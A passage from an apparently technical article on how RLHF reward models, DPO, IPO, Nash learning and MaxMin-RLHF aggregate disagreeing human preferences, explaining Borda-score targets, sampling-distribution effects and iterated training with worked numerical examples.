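| Treatment | Daily semaglutide tablets at a stated dose, compared with placebo | The two systems, including model versions, standing instructions, tools and settings |
| Population | Adults with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar stayed too high on diet and exercise | The people whose preferences count, the prompts they would send, and the pairs of responses they would choose between |
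| Variable | Change in HbA1c from the start to week 26 | What a person records for each pair, under which instructions, how soon after reading, and with or without the option of a tie |
| Intercurrent events | Stopping the tablets, or taking a rescue drug | Events that change or prevent the judgement, such as a user leaving the conversation before giving one, and the strategy for each |
| Summary measure | Difference between the groups' average changes | The rule for combining judgements, such as a win rate, with the weight of each person and prompt and the treatment of ties |

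## What a reward model estimates when people disagree

The InstructGPT paper left open what to do when labelers disagree. Its reward model still had to give each response a single score, so the fitting procedure settled disagreements by an unstated rule. Later work showed that, under idealized conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores, a scoring method used in voting.

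A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another response drawn from the sampling distribution, which is the distribution of responses offered for comparison. If 60% of people prefer response A to B, 80% prefer A to C, and B and C are the only alternatives and equally common, then A's Borda score is 70%. The score depends on which responses are compared and how often, as well as on people's preferences.

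### The theorem and its proof

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They consider one prompt and assume unlimited comparisons, so the fit depends on the true share of people who prefer each response to each other one. They also assume an unrestricted reward function, which can give any response any score without affecting the other scores. The two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution *D*, and the best-fitting scores are finite. The proof applies to people who disagree because it does not require their choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

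Let *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*, counting a response drawn against itself as a tie. The loss is the one from InstructGPT's second stage, with population shares in place of individual choices:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

The first step is to ask how the loss changes when one response's score moves a little and the others stay put. The derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) is

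$$D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\big]$$

At the scores *r*\* that minimize the loss, this must be zero for every response. *D*(*y*) is positive for any response that appears in the data, so the average must be zero, which gives

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\big]$$

The middle expression is how often people prefer *y* to its rivals, and the right-hand one is how often the reward model predicts they will. The fitted model gets this average rate right for every response, even if it is wrong about particular pairs.

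Let *f*(*t*) be the predicted average for a response with score *t*, which is the mean of σ(*t* − *r*\*(*z*)) over the rivals *z*. Because σ is strictly increasing, so is *f*. The previous equation becomes Borda(*y*) = *f*(*r*\*(*y*)), with the same *f* for every response, so one response has a higher *r*\* than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Most of this is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of averages to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did in 1957, but all of them assumed that the contests followed the model. Anderson and colleagues published a version close to the one above in 2009. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*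 (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues showed that DPO follows the same ranking.

An actual reward model does not meet the second assumption, because a single network scores every response to every prompt, and a change that raises one score moves others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model that adds up fixed features with learned weights can reverse even a unanimous preference between two responses if that helps it fit other pairs better. The standard method therefore targets the Borda ranking, but a particular reward model may not reproduce it.

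### When disagreement is only noise

Developers usually describe reward modelling as recovering a shared judgement from noisy answers. This is correct when everyone has the same underlying scores and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, because the fit then recovers the differences between those scores exactly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove something similar under a weaker condition. They compare the learned ranking with average utility, which is how much people value a response on average. Apart from some unusual distributions, the reward model ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition reasonably describes annotators who are checking which of two summaries is more accurate and sometimes misread one, because their errors follow the same pattern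 for every response.

The condition fails when some responses divide people more than others do. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal-sized groups of readers and three summary lengths.

| Summary | Readers who like long summaries | Readers who like short summaries | Readers who slightly prefer medium | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
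| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility. But if each reader chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer it to either of the others 50.3% of the time, so it has the highest Borda score. Its lead is tiny, so training would favour it only slightly, but the order is still the reverse of the one given by average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable responses over those with both strong support and strong opposition, and they mention the old complaint that it rewards blandness. A developer might well want such a compromise, but the claim would then be about how widely people accept a response rather than how much they value it.

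Pooling sometimes does little harm. Shirali and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on real chatbot responses with simulated preferences. One type of user preferred long responses, another short ones and a third those in between. A reward model trained on the pooled choices agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, even though the first two types had opposite preferences. The researchers then trained only on labels on which all three types agreed, a method that in theory recovers average utility. Agreement rose to 93.9%, but more than half of the original errors remained.

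### A minority with more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company that makes a chatbot for college applicants. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some low-income students miss information that would have shown them how to afford college.

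If 80% of the users have high incomes, mentioning the grant raises average utility whenever a low-income student gains more than four times what a high-income student loses. The comparisons don't record either amount.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse a case simple enough to work out by hand. People choose between an option and an alternative that everyone values at 0. For 70% of them the option is worth +1, and for the other 30% it is worth −3. The units are those of the Bradley–Terry model, so someone who values the option at +1 chooses it 73% of the time and someone who values it at −3 chooses it 5% of the time. Across the population, the share of choices that go to the option is

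$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-3)\approx 0.7\times 0.731+0.3\times 0.047\approx 0.526$$

With only two responses, the reward model can match this share exactly by giving the option the score *r* for which σ(*r*) = 0.526, which is about +0.10. But the option's average utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2. Training on the learned reward therefore makes the option more likely, although the population would on average be better off with the alternative.

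Stronger opposition from the minority hardly changes the learned reward:

| Minority's utility for the option | Share of choices for the option | Learned reward | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 59.2% | +0.37 | +0.4 |
| −2 | 54.8% | +0.19 | +0.1 |
| −3 | 52.6% | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| −10 | 51.2% | +0.05 | −2.3 |
| −100 | 51.2% | +0.05 | −29.3 |

Someone at −3 already rejects the option 95% of the time, so stronger dislike can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. When both groups feel equally strongly, as in the top row, the learned reward is close to average utility. With the minority at −3, the learned reward has the wrong sign when the majority makes up between about 66% and 75% of the population. Below that range the learned reward and average utility are both negative, and above it they are both positive.

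### Why the comparisons cannot reveal average utility

A better formula would not solve the developer's problem. Suppose everyone in a second population values the option at about +0.10. They too would choose it 52.6% of the time. If each person makes one anonymous choice, the two populations produce the same data, however many people take part. Any method that uses only these data must give the same answer for both, even though the option's average utility is −0.2 in the first population and +0.10 in the second.

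Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that comparisons cannot in general reveal even how responses rank by average utility. They modelled people who always choose what they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous relation between utility and the chance of choosing a response. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) trace the difficulty to the curve of the logistic function. If the chance of choosing a response rose in a straight line with its utility, the average of many people's choices would reveal the average of their utilities. But the logistic curve is steep near zero and flat far from it, so the same change in utility affects an undecided person's choices much more than a committed person's. Gölz and colleagues also prove that with one comparison per person, every method loses part of the achievable average utility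 in some populations.

To distinguish the two populations, a developer needs either more data or an extra assumption. For example, the developer could ask each person the same question twice. If people do not simply remember and repeat their first answer, those in the divided population would give the same answer both times about 70% of the time, because most of them have a real preference. Those in the nearly indifferent population would do so only about 50% of the time. Shirali and colleagues similarly use pairs of comparisons by the same person to estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. InstructGPT's researchers had many judgements from each labeler but did not use them in this way.

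Response times are another source of information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two alternatives and decides once the evidence reaches a threshold. A person tends to decide sooner when the difference in utility is larger. If everyone has the same threshold, the people at −3 would decide in about 40% less time, on average, than the nearly indifferent people. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover average utility, even when each person makes only one choice.

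They tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They measured how closely each method's estimate matched the direction of the average of the participants' individually estimated preferences, where 1 means the same direction. Their method reached about 0.998, and the standard one levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is consistent but small, and the task is much simpler than judging two pages of text. An annotator may take a long time because the responses are long or because she is careful, and neither reason indicates how much she prefers one of them. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for such differences, but standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

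### Whose preferences count for less

The two-group case involves a single pair of responses. Aouad and colleagues also calculated how the standard method combines people's preferences over many pairs. They describe each response by a list of features, and each person by a vector β of weights that give the value she puts on each feature. If the differences in features between compared responses follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, the reward model's own weights are proportional to

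$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big],\qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)\big]$$

where *X* is the difference in features and σ′(*z*) = σ(*z*)(1 − σ(*z*)). To recover average utility, *w* would have to be the same for everyone. But σ′ is 0.25 for a person who is equally likely to choose either response and about 0.01 for one who chooses the same response 99% of the time. People who are often undecided therefore receive more weight than people with strong preferences.

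Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that people with very strong preferences have a limited but nonzero influence on the learned reward, although the paper concludes that in the limit the method ignores those who care most. As preferences grow very strong, the weight *w* shrinks in proportion to 1/strength, so weight times strength levels off at a fixed value above zero. Suppose one person's utility differences across the compared pairs have a standard deviation of 1, and another person has the same tastes but ten times as strong. The second person contributes ten times as much to average utility but only 1.9 times as much to the learned reward. Even someone with preferences a thousand times as strong would contribute less than twice as much to the learned reward as the first person.

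It is less clear how much weight strong preferences ought to have. In all these calculations, the strength of a preference means how consistently a person chooses, which may not match how much the outcome matters to her. Someone may always pick the shorter response out of habit, for example, while hardly caring which one she gets. Adding up such utilities assumes that a unit of consistency is worth the same to everyone. Giving strong preferences more weight would help the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

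Hidden disagreement can also come from the instructions annotators are given. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, and the model trained on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%. A model trained on both halves, without data on which instructions applied to which comparison, did so for 25.1%. Annotators had not said how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, so this compromise came from the mixture of data and the fitting rule.

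### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a different way to fit the reward model. The standard loss tries to match how often people choose each response. Their sign estimator looks for the reward function that puts the chosen response ahead in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin. With *Y* = 1 when a person chooses the first response and 0 otherwise, it minimizes

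$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\text{sign}\big(u(x_1)-u(x_2)\big)\big]$$

Each comparison that the function *u* orders correctly lowers the loss by one, and each that it orders wrongly raises it by one.

The method recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are symmetric around the average. Let Δ be the average utility of one response minus that of another. Each person's own difference is Δ plus a deviation, and symmetry means that a deviation of +*d* is as common as one of −*d*. When Δ is zero, these deviations cancel out and the choices split evenly. Raising Δ makes everyone more likely to choose the first response, so it wins more than half of the choices exactly when Δ is positive. A method that follows the majority therefore ranks the two responses correctly by average utility.

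The standard method can get the average preference wrong even when people's weights are symmetric around that average. An example in the appendix has two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Half of the people give detail a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of −1, while the other half give detail 0 and warmth 1. The average weights are therefore 1 for detail and 0 for warmth. The first group has stronger preferences and so counts for less in the standard fit. If the two features vary independently and equally, the learned reward gives warmth about 23% as much weight as detail. The sign estimator correctly gives warmth no weight.

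To compare the two methods, Aouad and colleagues simulated a population of 200 personas, each imitating a real American who had answered about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received a summary of one person's answers and estimated the probability that the person would prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers used these probabilities to work out a utility function for each persona, so they knew the average utility that both methods were meant to estimate.

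| Measure of error | Standard method | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered differently from average utility | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Angle between the learned and the true feature weights | 63.2° | 41.6° |
| Pairs ordered differently, after the researchers exaggerated the personas' differences | 18.2% | 11.2% |

An angle of 0° means the learned weights point in the same direction as the true weights, and 90° means the two are unrelated. Both methods do better on pairs than their angles might suggest, presumably because the responses hardly differ on many of the 2,880 features, so errors in the weights on those features matter little.

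The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method can help even when the theory does not guarantee it. But personas simulated by a language model imitating survey respondents may disagree less, or in more regular ways, than real people do. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human-feedback datasets, where the method also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard one. Those tests cannot show whether it came closer to average utility, because nobody knows the average utility of real annotators.

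The sign estimator also has practical drawbacks. Its loss changes in jumps, so the researchers had to replace it with a smooth approximation that they made steeper during training. The error bound they prove shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes roughly eight times as much data.

The sign estimator does not fix the two-group case. Utility is 1.2 above the average of −0.2 for 70% of the people and 2.8 below it for the other 30%, so the distribution is far from symmetric. The option wins 52.6% of the choices, so the sign estimator ranks it above the alternative, just as the standard method does. The symmetry assumption fails in the same way for the Pell Grant, or for any response that matters a great deal to a few people and very little to the rest. The sign estimator is a good way to estimate average utility when the assumption holds. Otherwise it estimates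 what the majority prefers, and a developer who uses it should state that.

### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several judgements of each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the summary measure, even if the aim is only to remove noise before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

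Suppose that 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and each pair is compared equally often. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, so its average win rate is 55%. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 72.5%. A reward model fitted to the individual choices therefore ranks B first. If the same choices are first reduced to a majority vote for each pair, A has two wins and B has one, so the model ranks A first. This second fit needs a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite, because A no longer loses any comparison.

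In the two-group case, a majority vote among three randomly chosen people would raise the option's share from 52.6% to 53.9%. With a very large panel, the share would approach 100%, and the data would no longer show that anyone had objected. A developer can avoid this change by keeping every vote.

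## How the choice of compared responses changes the result

A Borda score is an average over the responses a developer offered for comparison. A different mix of responses can change that average even if nobody's preferences change. An example from Shirali and colleagues shows that a small change in the mix can reverse a ranking.

### Adding a response that nobody likes best

Two equal-sized groups judge responses A and B. Group 1 values A at 6 and B at 1, while group 2 values A at 3 and B at 9. The average utility is 4.5 for A and 5 for B. Response C is worth 2 to everyone, so it is nobody's favourite. If each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the shares are as follows.

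| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| A preferred to C | 98.2% | 73.1% | 85.7% |
| B preferred to C | 26.9% | 99.9% | 63.4% |

Suppose the developer offers only A and B, equally often. Counting a response drawn against itself as a tie, B has a Borda score of 50.1% and A has 49.9%. With all three responses equally common, the scores become

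$$\text{Borda}(A)=\frac{0.500+0.498+0.857}{3}\approx 0.62,\qquad \text{Borda}(B)=\frac{0.500+0.502+0.634}{3}\approx 0.55$$

and A leads. Both groups prefer A to C, but group 1 slightly prefers C to B, so C is an easier opponent for A than for B.

C does not have to be common for this to happen. If *c* is the share of sampled responses that are C, then

$$\text{Borda}(A)-\text{Borda}(B)\approx 0.2225\,c-0.0021\,(1-c)$$

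which is zero when *c* is about 0.94%. Below that share B ranks first, and above it A does, however the remaining samples divide between A and B. Shirali and colleagues also give a version in which C is worth 4 to everyone, and there the order changes at about 3.7%.

The threshold is this low because A and B almost tie when people compare them directly. The threshold rises as B's majority grows. If 55% of people preferred B to A and the other shares stayed the same, C would have to make up about 18% of the samples before A took the lead.

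Neither order is a mistake, because A's score depends on the responses it is compared with, just as a drug can look better or worse depending on whether the trial compares it with a placebo or another drug. The estimand should therefore include the distribution from which the compared responses are sampled, as part of the population of comparisons. Most of the compared responses for InstructGPT came from the supervised model, so the learned scores reflect how well a response did against that model's typical output.

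### What DPO recovers when people differ

DPO's result also depends on the sampling distribution. DPO would maximize average utility, with the usual penalty β on drift, if the share of people preferring B to A were the logistic function of the average difference in utility. In the example, the average difference is 0.5, so the share would be 62%. The actual share is 50.2%, because strong preferences on the two sides nearly cancel out.

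Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO instead settles on the model π for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}\right)\right]=\text{Borda}(y)$$

for every response *y*, where *D* is the sampling distribution. A fitted reward model's scores satisfy the same condition, so DPO too follows the Borda ranking, in how much it raises each response's probability. It does not necessarily give the response with the highest Borda score most often, since the starting model may have strongly favoured another.

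Solving these equations for the example, with the three responses equally common, gives A a lead of 0.32 over B. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer A to B, when only 49.8% do. This error arises because the model must also fit the comparisons between A and C, which A wins easily. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.32 multiplies A's probability relative to B's by about 24. If annotators had never seen C, training would have multiplied B's probability relative to A's by about 1.09. Training on average utility would have multiplied it by about 150.

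How consistently people choose can also change the order. In the version where C is worth 4 and all three responses are equally common, A ranks above B. If people choose less consistently, so that each difference in utility affects their choices half as much, B ranks above A. Average utility is the same in both cases.

### A formula that contains the sampling distribution

The dependence is easier to see in identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO that Azar and colleagues proposed to reduce the overfitting that comes with relying on the Bradley–Terry model. IPO directly maximizes how often people prefer the model's responses to responses from the sampling distribution, minus the penalty on drift. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, use its exact solution, which in the notation used so far is

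$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,\text{Borda}(y)/\beta} $$

This is the formula from which DPO is derived, with the Borda score in place of the reward, so the result depends directly on the sampling distribution. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often and β is again 0.1. If the comparisons also contain all three equally often, the trained model gives A 65% of the time, B 31% and C 4%. If A and B are the only responses, it gives A 49.5% of the time and B 50.5%.

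IPO's result varies with *D* for almost any set of preferences. For DPO, Chen and colleagues prove that the result is the same under every sampling distribution exactly when the population's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. (They consider only distributions in which every response has some chance of appearing.)

If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, one set of scores predicts the share for every pair correctly. Sampling some pairs more often than others doesn't change these scores, because there is no error to trade off between pairs. To prove the converse, suppose DPO gives the same scores under every sampling distribution. If nearly all the samples come from two responses, the scores must match the share for that pair. The same argument works for any other pair, so the one set of scores must match every share, which means the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

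In the example, the Bradley–Terry model fits each group's preferences but not the combined preferences of both groups. A and B almost tie, and 63.4% of people prefer B to C, so a single set of Bradley–Terry scores would imply that 63.2% prefer A to C. The true share is 85.7%. No scores can match all three comparisons, so the sampling distribution determines which comparison has the largest error in the fitted model.

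### Why more data does not help

More comparisons reduce random error in the estimated shares. A million direct comparisons of A and B would probably be enough to show that B is slightly ahead, but DPO could still rank either one first, depending on how often C appeared in the rest of the data. Gölz and colleagues bound the distance between the Borda scores in a finite dataset and the values those scores approach as more users take part. Those values are averages weighted by the sampling distribution, so they still depend on how often each response is compared.

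A developer who knew the share for every pair could calculate Borda scores under any sampling distribution by reweighting those shares. This is easy with three responses, but an open-ended prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses. Most pairs never appear in the data, so the developer would have to rely on a model to estimate their shares. The developer would still have to say which distribution the scores are meant to describe.

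### When the ranking is stable

If response A does at least as well as response B against every response in the pool, including A and B themselves, no choice of weights on those responses can put B ahead. Chen and colleagues show that every pair of responses can be labeled A and B in this way if the population's preferences are strongly transitive. Preferences are strongly transitive if the responses can be ordered from best to worst so that, for any three, the majority for the best over the worst is at least as large as the majorities for the best over the middle one and for the middle one over the worst. IPO then produces the same order under every sampling distribution, and so does DPO with unlimited data, since it also ranks by Borda score.

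The three-response example violates strong transitivity, a weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry model, which always satisfies it. Majorities prefer B to A and A to C, so strong transitivity requires B's share against C to be at least as large as A's. But B gets 63.4% against C, and A gets 85.7%.

Without strong transitivity, IPO's ranking can depend heavily on how the compared responses are sampled. For any number of responses above two, Chen and colleagues construct preferences under which one response beats each of the others in a majority vote, yet IPO can rank it anywhere from first to second from last. They also prove that whenever such a response exists, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first. One such distribution draws almost every sample from the winner, because the winner ties with itself and every other response loses to it. But a developer would need to know the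 winner in advance or estimate it from earlier comparisons, and Chen and colleagues leave open how best to do that.

To find out how often sampling could matter in practice, Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They treated the answer options for each question as responses, estimated how much different groups valued each option, and calculated Borda scores under various sampling distributions. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all four options were sampled equally often, the option next to "not at all likely" had the highest Borda score, although none of the three political groups ranked it first and "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change which option had the highest Borda score.

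The researchers chose that question as an illustration, and most questions were more stable. Among 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, non-uniform sampling could change the order of the options in 306 (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough to change the order. These counts include every question where at least one sampling distribution would change the result, so a typical distribution may change fewer. The respondents picked one answer from a short list rather than comparing two texts, so the rates for chatbot responses could be higher or lower.

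The choice of compared responses can change the trained model even when it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. For example, suppose two good responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 1 and 0, and a poor one has a score of −5. If 80% of the samples are the poor response and the good ones share the rest equally, IPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the better good response's probability to the other's by 1.6. If only 10% of the samples are the poor response, the factor is 8. Nearly everyone prefers either good response to the poor one, so comparisons with the poor one do little to distinguish the good ones. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for strongly transitive preferences that meet a further condition, sampling more of the highly ranked responses widens the gaps between them and makes the trained model less varied. In the example, DPO would give the same result under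 both samplings because the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

### Near-duplicate responses

When a developer samples several responses to a prompt from a language model, some are often paraphrases of each other or make the same points in a different order. Halpern and colleagues explain that each version counts as a separate opponent in a Borda score, so the number of versions affects the scores of other responses.

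Suppose a pool for the example contains 100 versions of A, 100 of B and one of C, and that people value all versions of a response equally. C makes up 0.5% of the pool, so B ranks above A. Adding one paraphrase of C raises its share to 0.99% and moves A above B, even though the paraphrase adds no information about what people prefer.

Duplicates can also change how much probability the trained model gives to an answer as a whole, because each version receives its own score and probability. Developers can often find and merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle because they may differ in ways that matter to some readers. Halpern and colleagues describe a requirement that Procaccia and colleagues formalized with a measure of distance between responses. If a response very similar to an existing one is added, the two should receive nearly equal rewards, and the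 rewards of unrelated responses should stay almost unchanged. Standard Bradley–Terry training does not guarantee this.

Halpern and colleagues regard the number of versions of an answer as largely an accident of sampling and filtering. That seems right if the claim is about which of several distinct answers people prefer. But a developer may instead want to know how often people would prefer a response to the one the current model would have produced. For that purpose, an answer the model gives in fifty different wordings should count in proportion to how often users would see it. Whether to merge duplicates therefore depends on the estimand, and a developer needs to decide this before calculating the scores.

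### Training on the model's own outputs

So far the sampling distribution has been fixed, but developers often train in rounds. The latest model writes new responses, people compare them, and developers use the comparisons to train the next version. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which this worked better than training once on a fixed dataset. Training in rounds also means that the result of one round determines what people compare in the next.

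They model the process with two settings. The first is the share of compared responses that come from the latest model, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The second is how closely the reference model follows the latest model. The penalty discourages drift from this reference model.

The choice of reference model can greatly affect the result even when the sampling does not. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, and a model starts by giving each half of the time. One round of IPO with β = 0.1 raises the favoured response to 52.5%. If the reference stays fixed, further rounds don't change this. If the latest model becomes the reference after every round, the small advantage accumulates, and after 50 rounds the model gives the favoured response 99.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that with a reference updated this way, a model eventually gives only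 the top response whenever preferences are strictly strongly transitive, a slightly stronger condition. Keeping some weight on the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the model can still strongly favour one response. With 90% of the weight on the latest model and 10% on the original, the favoured response in this example would settle at about 73%.

Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank responses X, Y and Z as X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. If the current model often gives X, the next comparisons will contain many Xs, and Z will do well because most people prefer it to X. Training then makes Z more common, which favours Y in the next round, and Y's success then favours X.

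Whether the model settles depends on the penalty β, the reference, and the share of compared responses that come from the latest model. When a fixed reference gives the three responses equally often and all compared responses come from the latest model, Chen and colleagues' conditions imply that IPO keeps oscillating if β is below about 0.10, and DPO if β is below about 0.38. A larger penalty β makes each step smaller, and responses from a fixed source dampen the swings. For example, IPO with β = 0.05 would settle from any starting point if less than about a third of the responses came from the latest model. If the reference always follows the latest model, no value of β prevents the oscillation.

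To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset from NVIDIA with 35,331 responses, each scored on several qualities. They took four responses to a prompt, picked a quality at random for each pair, and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability with the logistic function. After filtering, they had 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 with cycles. They then simulated 3,000 rounds of IPO on each.

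On the cyclic sets, the swings grew on average as the reference followed the latest model more closely, or as the product of update strength (1/β) and the latest model's share of the samples increased. Their size varied widely between sets. On the strongly transitive sets, the same changes drove the simulated model towards giving a single response almost every time.

The simulations agree with the theory, but they updated tables of four probabilities rather than training a language model. The cycles also came partly from how the comparisons were constructed, since judging each pair on a different quality can produce a cycle that no annotator expressed. Real annotators may also care about different qualities, but the 118 cyclic sets don't show how often their preferences would form a cycle.

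Cycles can also make a series of win rates misleading. Suppose a developer releases a model that always gives X, followed by versions that always give Z, then Y, then X again. Each version would win two thirds of its comparisons with the one before, so the developer could truthfully report three improvements in a row, even though the last model would be identical to the first. To claim progress over the whole series, the developer would have to compare the latest version directly with the earliest.

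## Training methods that aggregate disagreement by other rules

A developer who does not want the Borda ranking can train a model on a different summary measure. The choice can matter a lot, even with three groups of people and three responses to one prompt. The table gives each group's utilities.

| Group | Share of people | Response *a* | Response *b* | Response *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10 | 9 | 5 |
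| 2 | 34% | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 15% | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Average utility | | 5.70 | 7.99 | 6.09 |

If people always choose the response they value more, 66% prefer *a* to *b* and 51% prefer *a* to *c*, so *a* wins both its majority votes. But 85% prefer *b* to *c*, which gives *b* the highest Borda score, measured here as the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the other two (0.595 for *b* and 0.585 for *a*). Response *b* also has the highest average utility. Response *c* loses both its majority votes, but it is the only one that every group values at 5 or more, so it is the best single response for whichever group does worst.

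Suppose group 3 values *b* at −20 instead of 0. Its members already ranked *b* last, so no comparison changes. But the average utility of *b* falls to 4.99, and *c* now has the highest average.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training without a single score for each response. Their method uses a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. The language model then plays a game against an opponent, and each side chooses how often to give each response. A side's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other side's, with the usual penalty on drift. Training aims for the equilibrium of this game:

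$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) is the average of log(π(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) over the responses that π gives, the same measure of drift as in RLHF. Without the penalty, no other mix of responses wins more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium mix. If one response wins every majority vote, the model always gives that response. If preferences form a symmetrical cycle, as with X, Y and Z, it gives each one a third of the time.

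The best argument for Nash learning is that its target depends on the share of people who prefer each response in a pair, not on how often the pair appears in the data. In the earlier example where an unpopular response C moved A above B, a narrow majority prefers B to A and a large majority prefers B to C. Nash learning without a penalty would therefore always give B, however many copies of C the developer sampled.

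But a narrow majority can determine every response. In the three-group example, the model always gives *a*, which a third of the population values at 0. The penalty spreads the responses out, but not in proportion to how much people value them. With β = 0.01 and a starting model that gives all three responses equally often, the equilibrium is about 78% *a*, 22% *c* and less than 1% *b*. Response *c* keeps a sizable share because it almost ties with *a*, while *b*, which has the highest average utility, loses to *a* by a wide margin.

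Nash learning needs only anonymous comparisons, but its preference model has to predict the result of every comparison the game might produce. Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarization. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a simple self-play version may be unstable. They developed a more stable version and used it to train large language models.

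### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the egalitarian principle that society should maximize the utility of its worst-off members. They fit a separate reward model *r<sub>g</sub>* for each group *g* and choose the language model that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

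Under this rule, a small gain for a large group can't compensate for a large loss to a small one. In the example, always giving *c* would leave group 1 with 5. Giving *a* 9% of the time, *b* 29% and *c* 62% does better, because every group averages 6.6.

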